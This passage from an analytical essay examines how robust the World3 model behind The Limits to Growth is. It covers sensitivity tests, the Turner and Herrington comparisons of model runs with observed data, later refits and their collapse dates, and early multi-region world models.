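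The estimate assumes that the three errors are independent, and Heath and colleagues assumed the same of all their inputs. If the errors always slowed or sped up growth together, industry would do this badly in about one draw in six. If they tended to cancel, as the historical record suggests they should, it would happen less than once in twenty draws. The team kept runs that departed drastically from historical data, but considered them too few to affect the results.

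### Why this tests parameters and not structure

Varying World3's parameters doesn't test its equations, which are the same in every run. Suppose again that a country has 100 machines, and that a researcher believes it adds 10% to them each year and loses 5%. Unsure of both numbers, the researcher varies the first with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point and the second with one of 0.5. In a million random runs, the stock shrinks in about four and grows exponentially in the rest. But if the country really builds 10 machines a year, however many it has, the stock levels off at around 200. More runs would not reveal the mistake, because every run uses the rule that the country adds a percentage of its existing machines.

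World3's single resource stock has no inflow, which has a similar effect. No values of s, v or L can keep industry going forever, so changing them mainly affects when the decline comes and how steep it is. Heath and colleagues accept that the model is nearly guaranteed to collapse without an explicit renewable sector. They add that combining so many different things into single variables could cause larger errors than the parameters do. None of their runs included continuing technical progress.

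The test also varied the table functions in only a limited way. For each table in each run, the program drew one random number and used it to move all the points up or down together, so the table's general shape stayed the same. A draw of 0.2, for example, put every point at the 20th percentile of its own distribution. Tank-Nielsen points out that changing a table's shape can amount to changing the model's structure. If a rising line becomes a falling one, a balancing loop can become a reinforcing one, and if the line becomes flat, the loop disappears.

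The 95% result is therefore good evidence that the collapse does not depend on a particular choice of parameter values. Costa-Alves and colleagues also conclude that overshoot and collapse follow from World3's feedback structure and not from tuning. This does not answer the critics' main objection, which was to the structure itself.

### How robust the policy conclusion is

The recommendation to slow industrial growth depends less on the parameter values than the dates or the population figures do. Even the run that critics used against World3 supports it, because all three changes reduced industrial growth and the collapse came later or not at all.

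Costa-Alves and colleagues tested the policy more directly by using an optimizer to set how the world divides its industrial output from 2000 to 2100, with new shares every ten years. Some runs maximized a measure of human welfare, some minimized the ecological footprint, and others looked for compromises between the two. All the resulting policies invested less in industry than business as usual. In the policy with the smallest footprint, industrial investment fell to almost nothing and most of the output went to consumption.

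One compromise policy achieved about half of the possible reduction in footprint while keeping more than 90% of the welfare. But resources declined under every policy, because the optimizer could change only how output was divided, not how industry depends on resources. The optimizer also used a single set of calibrated constants, so the results show what is best for those values, not for the whole plausible range.

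The wording of a policy affects how well it works when the parameters are wrong. With the original values, replacing worn-out machines takes 22.6% of industrial output. If a government fixed investment at that share and the three industrial parameters were each 10% off in the unfavourable direction, capital would shrink by 1.4% a year and halve in about 50 years. With the opposite errors, it would grow by 1.4% a year and double in the same time. The Meadows team expressed the policy as a rule that investment must equal depreciation, which keeps capital constant in both cases. A government following this rule doesn't need to know the parameters in advance, as long as it can measure how much capital wears out each year.

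## What the runs claimed and how they compare with observed data

Sensitivity tests compare World3 with altered versions of itself. The model's runs can also be compared with data from the decades since 1972, and two researchers in particular have done this. How closely the runs should match the data depends on what the modellers claimed, and their own statements support two different answers.

### Forecasts or scenarios

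The Meadows team tried to keep readers from treating its graphs as forecasts. In *The Limits to Growth*, published by Potomac Associates, the team disclaimed exact predictions, left out the graphs' vertical scales and made the time axis vague. It wrote that its data were too poor to forecast even the world's food production in 2015, and that the exact timing of the collapse in the standard run had no meaning.

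In the same paragraph, the team wrote that without major changes in the present system, growth "will certainly stop within the next century, at the latest". It also expected that if demand kept growing exponentially, most of the important nonrenewable resources would be extremely costly in a hundred years, whatever new reserves, technologies or substitutes turned up. Both statements are conditional on things going on as before, which is what most people expect a forecast to assume.

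The team said "certainly" because it had chosen the most optimistic estimate in every doubtful case and had left out wars and epidemics. It reasoned that real growth would therefore probably end sooner than growth in the model. This argument applies to the numbers the team put in, but it doesn't account for the continuing technical progress the team left out.

Forrester went further in his 1971 paper on the behaviour of social systems, which was based on his testimony to a US House subcommittee. He used World2 to suggest that poor countries might be unwise to industrialize on the Western pattern. Advice like that needs more support than the general shape of a curve. If the limits are two centuries away, or if technology keeps postponing them, a poor country that follows the advice gives up a great deal for nothing.

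*Modelling Complexity for Policy* (Edmonds and Gershenson, 2013) warns against using a model for a purpose other than the one it was built and tested for. One of its examples is Thomas Schelling's simulation of racial segregation, which shows that neighbourhoods can separate without strong prejudice. This refutes the assumption that segregation must come from strong prejudice, but the simulation can't predict what any real city will look like. World3 similarly illustrates how growth, delays and a limit that growth erodes can produce a collapse. *The Limits to Growth* presented this illustration to the public partly in the language of prediction, and many critics attacked it as a prediction.

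Defenders have switched between the two purposes as well. Branderhorst's Harvard master's thesis, *Update to Limits to Growth* (2020), responds to the finding that small parameter changes can alter a run by pointing out that the modellers never meant World3 to predict. Later writing as Gaya Herrington, she summarized her results in the Club of Rome's *Data check on the world model that forecast global collapse* (2021) and said she knew of no other model that had "forecast this accurately several decades into the future". It is inconsistent to excuse World3 from prediction when its results prove sensitive but credit it with prediction when they fit.

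### The story that resources would run out by 2000

*The Limits to Growth* did not predict exhausted resources or a collapse by 2000, so the common claim that history refuted those predictions is false. Turner (2008) points out in *A Comparison of the Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality* that 95% of the resources are still in the ground in 1970 in the standard run, and that the world economy is still growing in 2000 in all the book's scenarios.

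Turner found an early version of this story in a 1972 New York Times book review, where three economists attributed to *The Limits to Growth* the claim that the world would exhaust its reserves of vital materials within 40 years. The story later reached textbooks and children's teaching materials, and the United Nations Environment Programme repeated it in 2002.

Some critics relied on a table in the Potomac Associates book that lists 19 minerals and fuels, with three different lifetimes for each. These are some of its figures, in years from about 1970:

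| | Known reserves, constant use | Known reserves, growing use | Five times the reserves, growing use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 11 | 9 | 29 |
| Petroleum | 31 | 20 | 50 |
| Copper | 36 | 21 | 48 |
| Chromium | 420 | 95 | 154 |
| Coal | 2,300 | 111 | 150 |

The second column comes from a short formula. If use starts at one unit a year and grows at a rate r, total use after T years is (e^(rT) − 1) ÷ r. Reserves that would last s years at constant use amount to s units, so they run out when:

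T = ln(rs + 1) ÷ r

For petroleum, s is 31 and r is 0.039, which gives 20 years.

Critics quoted the second column, in which gold runs out around 1980 and oil around 1990, and ignored the third. For its best estimate, the team used a more detailed model of a single resource instead of either column. The model included rising prices, better mining technology and substitution. In it, chromium stayed affordable for 125 years, and doubling the reserves added only 20 years.

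The critics had some basis for their claims. The book quotes, without objecting, an assessment that silver, tin and uranium "may" be in short supply by the turn of the century even at higher prices. But that assessment covered only three metals and described the shortages only as possible.

The ecologist Paul Ehrlich bet the economist Julian Simon that a basket of five commodities would become more expensive between 1980 and 1990, and Ehrlich lost. Many people took this as a defeat for *The Limits to Growth*, but as Branderhorst notes, nobody on the Meadows team made the bet, and World3 does not calculate commodity prices.

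### Measuring the gap

Turner, who worked at the Australian research agency CSIRO in 2008, knew of no earlier study that had compared the original runs with independent data. He scored the runs in two ways, and Herrington later adopted both.

The first is the normalized root mean square deviation, or NRMSD. It takes the gap between the run and the data at each date, squares it, averages the squares and takes the square root. Dividing by the average of the data turns the result into a percentage, so that people and tonnes of grain become comparable:

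NRMSD = √(average of (run − data)²) ÷ average of data

The second measure uses only the end of the series. It gives the percentage by which the run differs from the data in its last value and in its change over the last five years.

Suppose the data rise steadily from 100 to 120. Run A is always 10 too high, while run B matches perfectly and then turns down:

| | Year 0 | Year 5 | Year 10 | NRMSD | Last value | Last change |
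|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 100 | 110 | 120 | | | |
| Run A | 110 | 120 | 130 | 9.1% | +8% | 0% |
| Run B | 100 | 110 | 103 | 8.9% | −14% | −170% |

For run A, each gap is 10, so the NRMSD is 10 ÷ 110. Run B's NRMSD is slightly better, although the run has begun to collapse and the data have not. Only the rate of change shows this mismatch. When the difference in rate of change is below −100%, the run and the data are moving in opposite directions.

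The rate of change can mislead when the observed data hardly move, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero. If a quantity rises by 1 in reality and by 5 in the model, the difference is 400%, even if the modelled and observed values are almost equal.

Turner treated differences of up to 20% in value and NRMSD, and up to 50% in the rate of change, as within the uncertainty of the data and the model. These limits are judgements, not statistical thresholds. Herrington kept them and advised readers to look at the graphs as well.

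### Turner's comparison

Turner compared observed data for 1970 to 2000 with three runs from the original book: the standard run, the run with all four technologies, which he called "comprehensive technology", and the stabilized world. He left out earlier years because the modellers had used them to set up World3, so his study tests the runs against data that the modellers could not have seen.

These are the differences between each run and the data in 2000:

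| Variable | Data | Standard run | Comprehensive technology | Stabilized world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | UN estimates | 0% | 0% | −25% |
| Birth rate | UN estimates | +15% | +5% | −30% |
| Death rate | UN estimates | +40% | +10% | 0% |
| Resources left | Fossil fuels | −25% to −5% | 0% to +30% | −10% to +20% |
| Services per head | Electricity, literacy | −5% to +30% | +35% to +80% | +45% to +90% |
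| Food per head | Calories | −5% | +100% | +25% |
| Industrial output per head | UN production index | +5% | +35% | +10% |
| Pollution | Carbon dioxide | +15% | −55% | −55% |

Of the three runs, the standard run is the closest to the observed data. Its NRMSD was below 20% for every variable except the death rate. Turner concluded that the run matched both the size and the trend of nearly all the variables, and that the data supported the warning of an unsustainable path.

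His own figures for the trends are less favourable. They show that the model was less accurate for the variables that would stop growth than for those that describe it. In the standard run, resources shrank between 1.8 and 5.2 times as fast as in the data, depending on how much fossil fuel the world started with, and pollution rose 1.8 times as fast as observed. Both are well outside his 50% limit, and resources and pollution are what end growth in World3. The death rate, which ends population growth in the standard run, also failed on both measures.

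Some of the good scores also come from errors that cancel. The simulated birth and death rates were both too high, so the simulated population was still accurate. Turner reports that the Meadows team found similar pairs of errors in agriculture and population when it updated the model in 1992.

The other two runs were easy to reject. In the stabilized world run, births, investment and people's priorities change in the 1970s, which plainly did not happen. Rejecting the technology run is slightly more informative. If the world had cut pollution per unit of output to a quarter and doubled land yields from 1975, as that run assumes, food per person in 2000 would have been about twice what it was.

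### What the data series stand for

Edmonds and Gershenson ask how definitely each part of a model refers to something in the world. World3's population variable refers very clearly to the number of people alive. The model also treats persistent pollution as a single stock, which nobody measures, so a researcher has to choose a measurable series as a proxy.

Turner used carbon dioxide in the air as a proxy for pollution because it spreads worldwide, lasts a long time and has good records. The model starts with almost no pollution in 1900, so he subtracted that year's concentration, about 300 parts per million, from the later figures. The concentration rose from about 326 in 1970 to about 370 in 2000, so the proxy rose from 26 to 70, or to 2.7 times its 1970 level.

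This subtraction largely decides the result. Without it, carbon dioxide rose by only 13% in those thirty years. Herrington, in *Update to limits to growth*, later subtracted 297 instead of 300, and climate scientists usually measure from the pre-industrial level of about 280. Applying each baseline to Turner's runs gives roughly these differences in 2000:

| Baseline (parts per million) | Rise in the proxy, 1970–2000 | Standard run | Comprehensive technology |
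|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | × 2.7 | +15% | −55% |
| 297 | × 2.5 | +23% | −52% |
| 280 | × 2.0 | +59% | −38% |

A change of 3 parts per million puts the standard run just outside the 20% limit. With the pre-industrial baseline, the technology run is closer to the data than the standard run is.

Herrington used plastic waste as a second proxy for pollution. At the end of her data, pollution in the business-as-usual run was 64% higher than the carbon dioxide series but 20% lower than the plastics series. The run can't have both overestimated and underestimated pollution, so the comparison is more informative about the proxies than about World3.

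For resources, Turner assumed that metals would never run short and counted only fossil fuels. His low estimate of the original stock was 60,000 exajoules, which leaves out most coal, and his high estimate was 150,000. By 2000, the world had used 24% of the stock on the low estimate, or 9% on the high one.

In World3, services are an amount per person, mainly of health care and education, but two of Herrington's three proxies for them are the shares of world income that go to health and to education. If incomes double and the share for health stays at 10%, people can buy twice as much health care, but the proxy doesn't change.

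Population, calories and industrial production are much better matches. But researchers usually have to set a series equal to the run in a starting year, 1970 for Turner and 1990 for Herrington, because the units differ. The comparison therefore tests only growth since that year.

### Herrington's comparison

Turner repeated his study in 2012 and 2014 and again found the standard run closest to the data. The graphs in SERC's *Standard run graphs from Turner (2014)* (2015) extend the data to 2010. Herrington expected the same result when she compared data available in 2019 with World3-03, the 2004 version of the model. She used that version's equivalents of Turner's three runs, plus BAU2, the run with doubled resources. She also added two variables, human welfare and the ecological footprint, for a total of ten.

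For each variable, Herrington counted which run came closest, provided that it stayed within the limits on both measures for at least one proxy. If several runs did equally well, she counted them all:

| | BAU | BAU2 | CT | SW | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Times closest | 4 | 6 | 7 | 3 | 2 |

She concluded that BAU2 and comprehensive technology (CT) fitted best. Growth stops in both scenarios within a decade or so of 2020, followed by collapse in BAU2 and a moderate decline in CT.

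The counts are less decisive than they look. Going by the differences Herrington published, all four runs appear to tie on the death rate, pollution and resources, which accounts for 12 of the 22 counts. None qualifies on food or the ecological footprint, which leaves five variables. BAU2 and CT share population, the birth rate and industrial output, BAU wins on services, and CT wins on welfare. One more year of data could reverse the welfare result. Herrington warns that CT won there only because its rate of change was 40% off, within the limit, while BAU2 and the stabilized world narrowly missed it at 62% and 67%.

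### Why the closest run changed

Turner never tested BAU2, which is part of the answer. As the two-stock economy showed, worlds that differ only in their resources share the same history until extraction costs begin to rise. Those costs begin to rise when 60% of resources remain, and in 2000 the standard run still had about 72%. Apart from the resource row, BAU2 therefore matches the data in Turner's table wherever the standard run does.

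Data on the remaining resource stock could have distinguished the standard run from BAU2. If the standard run had used 28% of its resources by 2000, leaving 72%, then BAU2, with twice the initial stock and the same use, would have used 14%, leaving 86%. Turner's data put the share remaining between 76% and 91%, a range that includes BAU2's figure but not the standard run's. His data therefore already favoured BAU2, though only weakly because the range is wide.

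Herrington included BAU2 but missed this clue. She wrote that BAU and BAU2 have the same resource curve because both start at 1 in 1900. But if each curve shows the fraction of its own starting stock that remains, the curves must differ, because using the same amount removes a smaller fraction of a larger stock.

CT also changed between the versions. In the 1972 run, the new technologies begin in 1975, so by 2000 it had had 25 years to diverge from reality. In World3-03, they start early in this century and need about 20 years to take full effect. CT and BAU2 therefore hardly differ before 2020, and a high score for CT mostly means that the world resembled BAU2 until recently.

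The version of the model doesn't explain everything, however. In her thesis, Branderhorst also compared newer data with the 1972 runs:

| | BAU | CT | SW | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turner, 2014 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Branderhorst, 2020 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

Even with the old model, the standard run (BAU) no longer fit the data better than the other runs. Some of Herrington's proxies differed from Turner's, but her later data also covered years in which the standard run stops growing. In her published figures for World3-03, BAU's rate of change in industrial output per head differs from the data by −107% on one proxy, which means that output had begun to fall in the run while observed output was still rising. On the other proxy, output in the run was growing at only a tenth of the observed rate.

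So the standard run fitted well as long as it was growing and began to fit worse when it turned.

### What a good fit can show

For most of the period since 1972, the figures would have been similar whether the world was heading for collapse or for a smooth levelling off, so data from those years give little support to one hypothesis over the other.

Simple extrapolations of population show how easy Turner's test is to pass. According to the Potomac Associates book, the world had 3.6 billion people in 1970 and was growing by 2.1% a year. Continuing that rate gives 6.7 billion in 2000, about 10% more than the actual 6.1 billion, with an NRMSD of roughly 5%. Both figures pass Turner's test, though the rate of change fails because real growth was slowing. Adding the 1970 increase of 76 million people every year does better. It gives 5.9 billion in 2000, only 4% too low, and its rate of change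 is within 10% of the data, while the standard run's was 25% off. A detailed model ought to beat null models of this kind, such as "no change", which Edmonds and Gershenson mention as rough alternatives to complicated models.

In fairness to World3, it calculates all eight variables from one set of equations, while a straight line needs a separate slope for each. Turner's main argument was that, because the model's sectors are linked, a serious flaw in one would spread to the others and cause many mismatches, so a good match on most variables makes such a flaw unlikely.

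This is not convincing, because the links for scarcity and heavy pollution have almost no effect during growth. At its level in 2000, for example, pollution shortens lives in the model by only about 0.2%. The equations behind these links could be badly wrong without noticeably changing any figure before 2000. Turner accepted part of this, writing that full confirmation would require either the collapse itself or advance knowledge that the model's thresholds and damage curves are accurate.

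Carbon dioxide, Turner's proxy for pollution, was far too low in 2000 to test those curves. In World3, life expectancy falls by 10% when pollution reaches 40 times its 1970 level. On his scale, that is a concentration of about 1,340 parts per million, more than three times the level in 2000. Turner was worried about 560 parts per million, which is 10 times the 1970 level on the same scale. In the model, that much pollution damages farmland but has almost no direct effect on life expectancy.

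The modellers deserve credit for a thirty-year extrapolation that was roughly right, but the comparison with observed data tested World3's projection of growth and didn't test its projection of collapse. A poor fit would have been more informative, because if industrial output had levelled off in the 1980s, the standard run would have been wrong about growth, and its account of how growth ends would hardly have mattered.

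### The turning points so far

The standard run reaches turning points that people can now check. According to Turner's 2014 paper, industrial output per head in the run begins a sharp decline in about 2015, death rates rise from 2020, and population falls after about 2030. A University of Melbourne summary of the paper told readers to expect the early stages of collapse soon. The economist John Quiggin, on his blog, called the 2015 date a big claim to make with less than four months to go.

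The figures that United Nations agencies and energy statisticians have published since then show no such turn:

| | Standard run | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial output per head | Falls sharply from about 2015 | Manufacturing output per head was higher in 2024 than in 2015 |
| Resource use | Falls as industry declines | Fossil fuel use was higher in 2024 than in 2015 |
| Death rate | Rises from 2020 | Rose during the COVID-19 pandemic, then fell back |
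| Population | Falls after about 2030, from a peak of about 7 billion | About 8.2 billion in 2025 and still growing |

The pandemic doesn't count as a success for the model because the team explicitly left epidemics out. Population is already about 17% above the standard run's peak.

In the last five years of Herrington's data, food per head fell in all four of her World3 runs, while actual food per head rose. The falls were between 0.9 and 2.4 times the size of the actual rise. More recent UN figures also show more calories per head in 2022 than in 2015. Branderhorst notes that the number of undernourished people had been rising since 2015, but this can happen while average food per head rises, and World3 calculates the average.

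Defenders can fairly reply that the team never claimed to know the dates, since the timing depends heavily on the assumed resource stock. But this means that the standard run, with its particular resource stock, is no longer a good description of business as usual. It also weakens the earlier argument from fit, because matching the years before the downturn does little to support a model that can misdate the downturn by decades.

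The declines in BAU2 and CT begin later, so most of them remain untested. However, one assumption behind CT already looks wrong. According to Herrington, CT requires pollution emissions to fall by 10% between 2000 and 2020 and by 48% by 2040. Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels instead rose by more than a third between 2000 and 2020, and the Club of Rome reports that the world's greenhouse gas emissions grew by another 380 million tonnes in 2025. CT could still score highest only because its outputs had barely begun to respond to the assumed fall in emissions when the data ended.

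A better test would look at the causes of decline as well as the totals. In the standard run, the share of industrial capital used to obtain resources starts to rise from 5% while the economy is still growing, so the change would be visible before output falls. Neither Turner's 2008 scores nor Herrington's include that share.

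## Refitting World3 to recent data

Turner and Herrington kept World3's constants unchanged and compared its runs with the data to see which came closest. In calibration, a researcher instead changes the constants to fit a run to the data as closely as possible. Usually a program runs the model many times and keeps the values that give the smallest error. The refitted run can then serve as a new projection, and the new values may show what the original modellers got wrong. Both uses depend on how much can be learned about the constants from the data.

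### Parameters that the data cannot separate

If a country adds 10% to its machines each year and loses 5%, the total grows by 5% a year. The total alone isn't enough to work out the two rates, because rates of 14% and 9% would produce the same growth. More years of the same data would not help, but a count of scrapped machines would reveal both rates.

*Think before you fit* (Preston, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between parameters that a researcher could learn in principle and those that the available data are good enough to reveal. It warns that poorly determined parameters can spoil predictions outside the data used for the fit. For example, if the data can't settle whether a country loses 5% or 9% of its machines each year, then they also can't settle whether half the machines would be gone about 14 years or about 7 years after the country stopped building them.

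### Services, industry and food from 1995 to 2012

Pasqualino, Jones and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Global Systems Today*, fitted World3-03 to data for 1995 to 2012. They started from BAU2 and used data on population, birth rate, life expectancy, arable land, industrial output and service output. Nobody has good figures for the world's remaining resources or its total pollution, so they first switched off both limits. Switching them back on hardly changed the fitted economic values. The team therefore could not tell from the data where the limits lie, and did not run the model past 2012.

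| | BAU2 | Fitted |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial capital needed for $1 of yearly output | $3.00 | $3.64 |
| Service capital needed for $1 of yearly output | $1.00 | $0.58 |
| Investment in services, compared with World3's rule | 1 | about 2 |
| Effect of services on health, compared with World3's rule | 1 | about 0.6 |

Services grew much faster than in BAU2, and industry grew more slowly. Service capital was over 70% more productive than in the model, but the extra services did less for health. The team's explanation is that much of the growth was in finance, while World3's service sector is mainly schools and hospitals.

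Pasqualino and colleagues attribute the lower productivity of industrial capital to investment in cleaner technology, because World3 raises the capital-output ratio when industry adopts it. That is possible, but anything else that reduced output per dollar of capital would have given the same ratio of 3.64.

They also found that farming produced more food and eroded less land than in BAU2. But before fitting, they had raised the share of food lost after harvest from 10% to 35% to account for waste. Each hectare then has to yield 38% more to deliver the same amount of food (0.9 ÷ 0.65 = 1.38). They acknowledge that this change may explain the result.

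### Thirty-five parameters and eight data series

Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023), in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, refitted the model and then ran it into the future. They selected 35 parameters of World3-03 and left out those that people had observed directly, such as the population in 1900. Their program worked as follows:

1. It ran the model and calculated the NRMSD, the measure of the gap that Turner had used, for eight data series. Most covered the last 50 years.
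2. It multiplied each score by a weight and averaged the results. Population had a weight of 1. Food, human welfare and the ecological footprint had 0.7, and industrial output, services, resources and pollution had 0.5.
3. It tried values for one parameter at a time between 50% and 150% of the starting value, with a grid setting of 60, while the others stayed fixed.
4. It kept the set of values with the lowest total and started the next round from there. It searched more finely around the best value, or widened the range if the best value lay outside it.

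Testing every combination of 60 values per parameter would take about 10^62 runs, so the program needs a shortcut. It can change one parameter at a time, but this can miss a better fit. In the machine example, suppose the program has reached a rate of 14% for adding machines and 9% for scrapping them, while records of scrapped machines weakly favour 5%. Lowering only the scrapping rate makes the stock grow too fast, and lowering only the rate of adding machines makes it grow too slowly. The program may therefore keep both values, even though lowering them together would improve the fit.

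The total fell from 0.332 for the standard run to 0.272, an improvement of 18%:

| Variable | BAU | Refit | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 0.021 | 0.018 | better |
| Industrial output | 0.806 | 0.474 | better |
| Services per head | 0.929 | 0.619 | better |
| Pollution | 0.675 | 0.337 | better |
| Ecological footprint | 0.462 | 0.343 | better |
| Food per head | 1.059 | 1.108 | worse |
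| Resources | 0.703 | 0.757 | worse |
| Human welfare | 0.089 | 0.178 | worse |

(Applying the stated weights to these scores gives totals of 0.338 and 0.281, so the published totals are slightly off, but the improvement is similar.)

Nebel and colleagues compared yearly rates of change for food, industry, services, resources and pollution, because the model's units differ from those of the data. A weighted total allows the fit to get worse for some variables as long as it improves enough for others. The refit's score for food is poor. If real food per head had grown at a steady rate, a model that predicted no growth would have scored 1, which is better than the refit's score.

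BAU also scored slightly better than BAU2 (0.332 against 0.347), which reverses Herrington's ranking. This lead comes entirely from industrial output, and BAU2 is ahead on the published scores when that series is excluded.

The refitted run has the same general shape as the standard run. Food peaks higher and a few years later, industrial output peaks higher but somewhat earlier, and pollution peaks about 50 years later. Resource depletion causes the collapse, which comes between 2024 and 2030. Food and resources are central to this collapse, but both fit the data worse after the refit.

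### What the fitted values mean

The program changed 21 of the 35 parameters, some of them drastically:

| Parameter | Default given in the paper | Fitted value |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime of industrial capital | 2 years | 15.24 years |
| Pollution transmission delay | 20 years | 116 years |
| Share of working-age people in the labour force | 0.75 | 1.02 |
| Time to turn farmland into urban land | 10 years | 0.53 years |
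| Initial resources | 1 trillion units | 1.3 trillion units |

A labour share of 1.02 is impossible, because it means 102 of every 100 working-age people are in the labour force. The program did not cap shares at 1. The error probably has little effect on the run, since Thissen found that workers almost always outnumber jobs in World3. For the same reason, the data contain almost no information about the true share. Urban land is similar, because building on farmland barely affects the standard run.

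The largest change in the table, the sevenfold rise in the lifetime of industrial capital, comes from an incorrect default of 2 years. Wolfram's *S_Avg_Life_Ind_Cap* gives the default as 14 years and cites page 221 of the 1974 technical report. With a lifetime of 2 years, half of all industrial capital would wear out each year, and the growth equation would give a decline of about 40% a year, so the standard run could never have grown. The fitted value of 15.24 years is 9% higher than 14, which adds about 0.6 percentage points to industrial growth.

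The paper does not explain the 2, which may have come from the neighbouring constant for the average life of agricultural inputs (2 years in Wolfram's *S_Avg_Life_Agr_Inp*). The mistake does not affect the run if it is only in the table, but it could have influenced other fitted values if the search really started from 2.

Some of World3's constants could never be determined from data on the model's outputs. World3 calculates industrial pollution by multiplying resource use by three constants: the fraction of resources that can become persistent pollution, an emission factor and a toxicity index. The refit raised them by 3%, 10% and 11%. Raising any one of them alone by 26% would have produced the same run.

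The two refits also disagree with each other:

| Parameter | Published model | Pasqualino and colleagues | Nebel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial capital-output ratio | 3 | 3.64 | 3 |
| Delay before health spending takes effect | 20 years | 21–25 years | 38 years |
| Delay before family size adjusts to social change | 20 years | 26–28 years | 13 years |

The two refits used different periods and data, so some disagreement is natural. But families adjust more slowly than the Meadows team assumed in one refit and faster in the other, so neither estimate is good evidence about real families.

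### How a good fit can hide a wrong structure

If the country builds 10 machines a year, however many it already has, a researcher who assumes exponential growth can still fit the first three years with a rate of 4.5% a year and errors below half a percent. After fifty years, the fitted model predicts about 920 machines, but the country has 192. The early fit doesn't reveal that the equation is wrong, because calibration compensated by shifting the growth rate slightly.

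The pollution delay in the refit looks like an error of this kind. With the fitted delay of 116 years, less than 2% of a steady new flow of pollution reaches the environment within 20 years, and half takes about a century to arrive. Under the original delay, 58% arrives within 20 years. The pollution data are concentrations of carbon dioxide in the air, and the gas enters the air as soon as it is emitted, so no physical process corresponds to the fitted delay.

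The mismatch in growth rates better explains the very long delay. Carbon dioxide was already in the air before industry added any, so its concentration rose by only about 0.4% a year from 1970 to 2000. In World3's standard run, pollution starts from almost nothing in 1900 and roughly triples between 1970 and 2000. A very long delay slows this growth and brings the model closer to the data.

This affects the main result, because the same delay pushes the pollution crisis decades into the future and leaves resource depletion as the cause of the collapse. Nebel and colleagues accept that the choice of carbon dioxide may have shifted the curve. They also say that the data on resources and pollution are the least accurate, so the real cause of a collapse is not entirely clear.

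Misfits that remain after calibration can be more useful than a low total error. Costa-Alves and colleagues found that industrial output per head still rose more slowly in their fitted run than in the data after 2000, and they traced this to the model's lack of productivity growth. They left resources out of the fit because proved reserves had grown as companies discovered more, while World3's resource stock can only shrink. They considered fitting the model's 53 table functions as well, but warned that this could overfit the data. Overfitting might remove the misfits without correcting their causes.

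### Using the refit to date a collapse

The date depends on the resource stock, and Nebel and colleagues found that the fitted stock depends on where the search starts. Starting from twice the standard stock led to the published 1.3 trillion units, while starting from the standard stock led to slightly less than 1 trillion, with a total error only a little higher. In the two-stock economy of capital and resources, extraction costs begin to rise in 2019 with 1 trillion units and in 2028 with 1.3 trillion, a nine-year difference that is longer than the window from 2024 to 2030.

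Other searches can also end at different sets of constants with nearly the same error. When Costa-Alves and colleagues started from the standard constants, their error settled at 0.826. The best of fifteen searches from different starting points reached 0.803.

The resource data could not have narrowed the range much, because they measure yearly changes in fossil fuel use, not how much fuel is left.

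Nebel and colleagues say that the timing of the peak "cannot be relied upon". Like the Meadows team, they trust the model's relations only while the variables are rising. They still give dates and cite falling education and human development scores and a higher death rate in 2020 as signs of the turn. Those changes coincided with the COVID-19 pandemic, the kind of short-term event they say the model cannot reproduce.

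Others have treated the dates as a forecast. Ugo Bardi, the chemist who defended World3 against Nordhaus, has long said that such models are illustrations, not predictions. But in *Are we on the Edge of Collapse?* (2025), he argues that they can become predictive as the future gets closer, and that people may soon be able to forecast a collapse the way they forecast a tropical storm's path. He adds that even hurricanes can change course at the last moment.

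The comparison with storms is weak. Forecasters can measure where a storm is now and have tested their equations on many earlier storms. But nobody can measure World3's remaining resources, and there has been no earlier global collapse to test the model on, so being closer to the event does not help.

In a guest post on Bardi's blog, *A New Calculation of Global Trends. Are we Close to Collapse?*, Warm (2026) entered the refitted values into the same program and got the same curves, with industrial output collapsing in 2025 or earlier. Warm noted that this collapse had not happened and attributed the error to data distorted by the pandemic. He then adjusted one parameter, the resource stock, until industrial output matched world motor vehicle production. The best fit was 1.55 trillion units, which puts the peak of industrial output at about now.

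Warm then checked this number against an extrapolation of past coal, oil and gas production, which gave 1.55 trillion tonnes for the world without China. The agreement is meaningless because World3's unit of resources is the amount an average person used in 1970, not a tonne. Warm also doubts that the two quantities are the same.

Broader measures of industry show no collapse so far. The United Nations Industrial Development Organization, whose industrial index the refit used, reported that world manufacturing grew 1.1% in the second quarter of 2025, its fifth consecutive quarter of growth (Maluleke, *Global Manufacturing in Q2 2025*, 2025). For the International Monetary Fund, Gweder and Silungwe (2026) report in *Global Industrial Production Picked Up in 2026Q1* that industrial production rose 0.5% in that quarter. S&P Global's *Global factory production rises in July but growth momentum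 cools* (2026) reports that factory output was still rising solidly in July. The refit's window for collapse runs until 2030, but its industrial peak of about 2023 was too early.

In the two-stock economy, raising the stock from 1.3 to 1.55 trillion units postpones the rise in extraction costs by about six years. Anyone can repeat this adjustment whenever a predicted date passes. Warm finds that three stock sizes match vehicle production about equally well, and he expects the figures for 2026 to 2028 to show which is right. But industry in the model collapses with all three, so if actual production kept rising, the same method would give a larger stock and a later collapse.

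## World models that added regions, inequality and social tension

Refitting World3 changes only its constants. The model still has no governments, classes or conflict, and it uses a single world average for food, goods and services. Modellers began to fill these gaps within two years of *The Limits to Growth*. Their models differ on what threatens society and what could save it, mostly because they rest on different assumptions about how people behave.

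### Ten regions instead of one

The systems engineer Mihajlo Mesarovic and Eduard Pestel, who had secured the funding for World3, wrote the Club of Rome's second report, *Mankind at the Turning Point* (1974). They divided the world into ten regions that traded with each other, each with its own population, economy and food supply. They left political decisions to the person running the model rather than writing equations for them. That person chose policies, such as the amount of foreign aid, and the computer calculated the consequences.

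They found no single global collapse. Regions got into trouble at different times and for different reasons, and food in South Asia was among the most urgent problems. Cooperation between regions gave better results than conflict.

World3's table relating food to life expectancy shows why dividing the world into regions matters. If two regions have equal populations, and one has 1.5 times the subsistence amount of food per person while the other has 0.5 times, the world average is exactly subsistence. World3 would then give everyone a life expectancy of 28 years, if nothing else affected it. Applied to each region separately, the same table gives 30.8 years in the first and 14 in the second, an average of 22.4. The average is lower because a food shortage shortens life far more than an equal surplus lengthens it.

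If the first region sends its surplus to the second, both return to 28 years. In Mesarovic and Pestel's model, the user chose whether the first region did this. Their case for cooperation therefore shows what cooperation could achieve, but the model cannot predict whether governments would cooperate.

### A model built to meet basic needs

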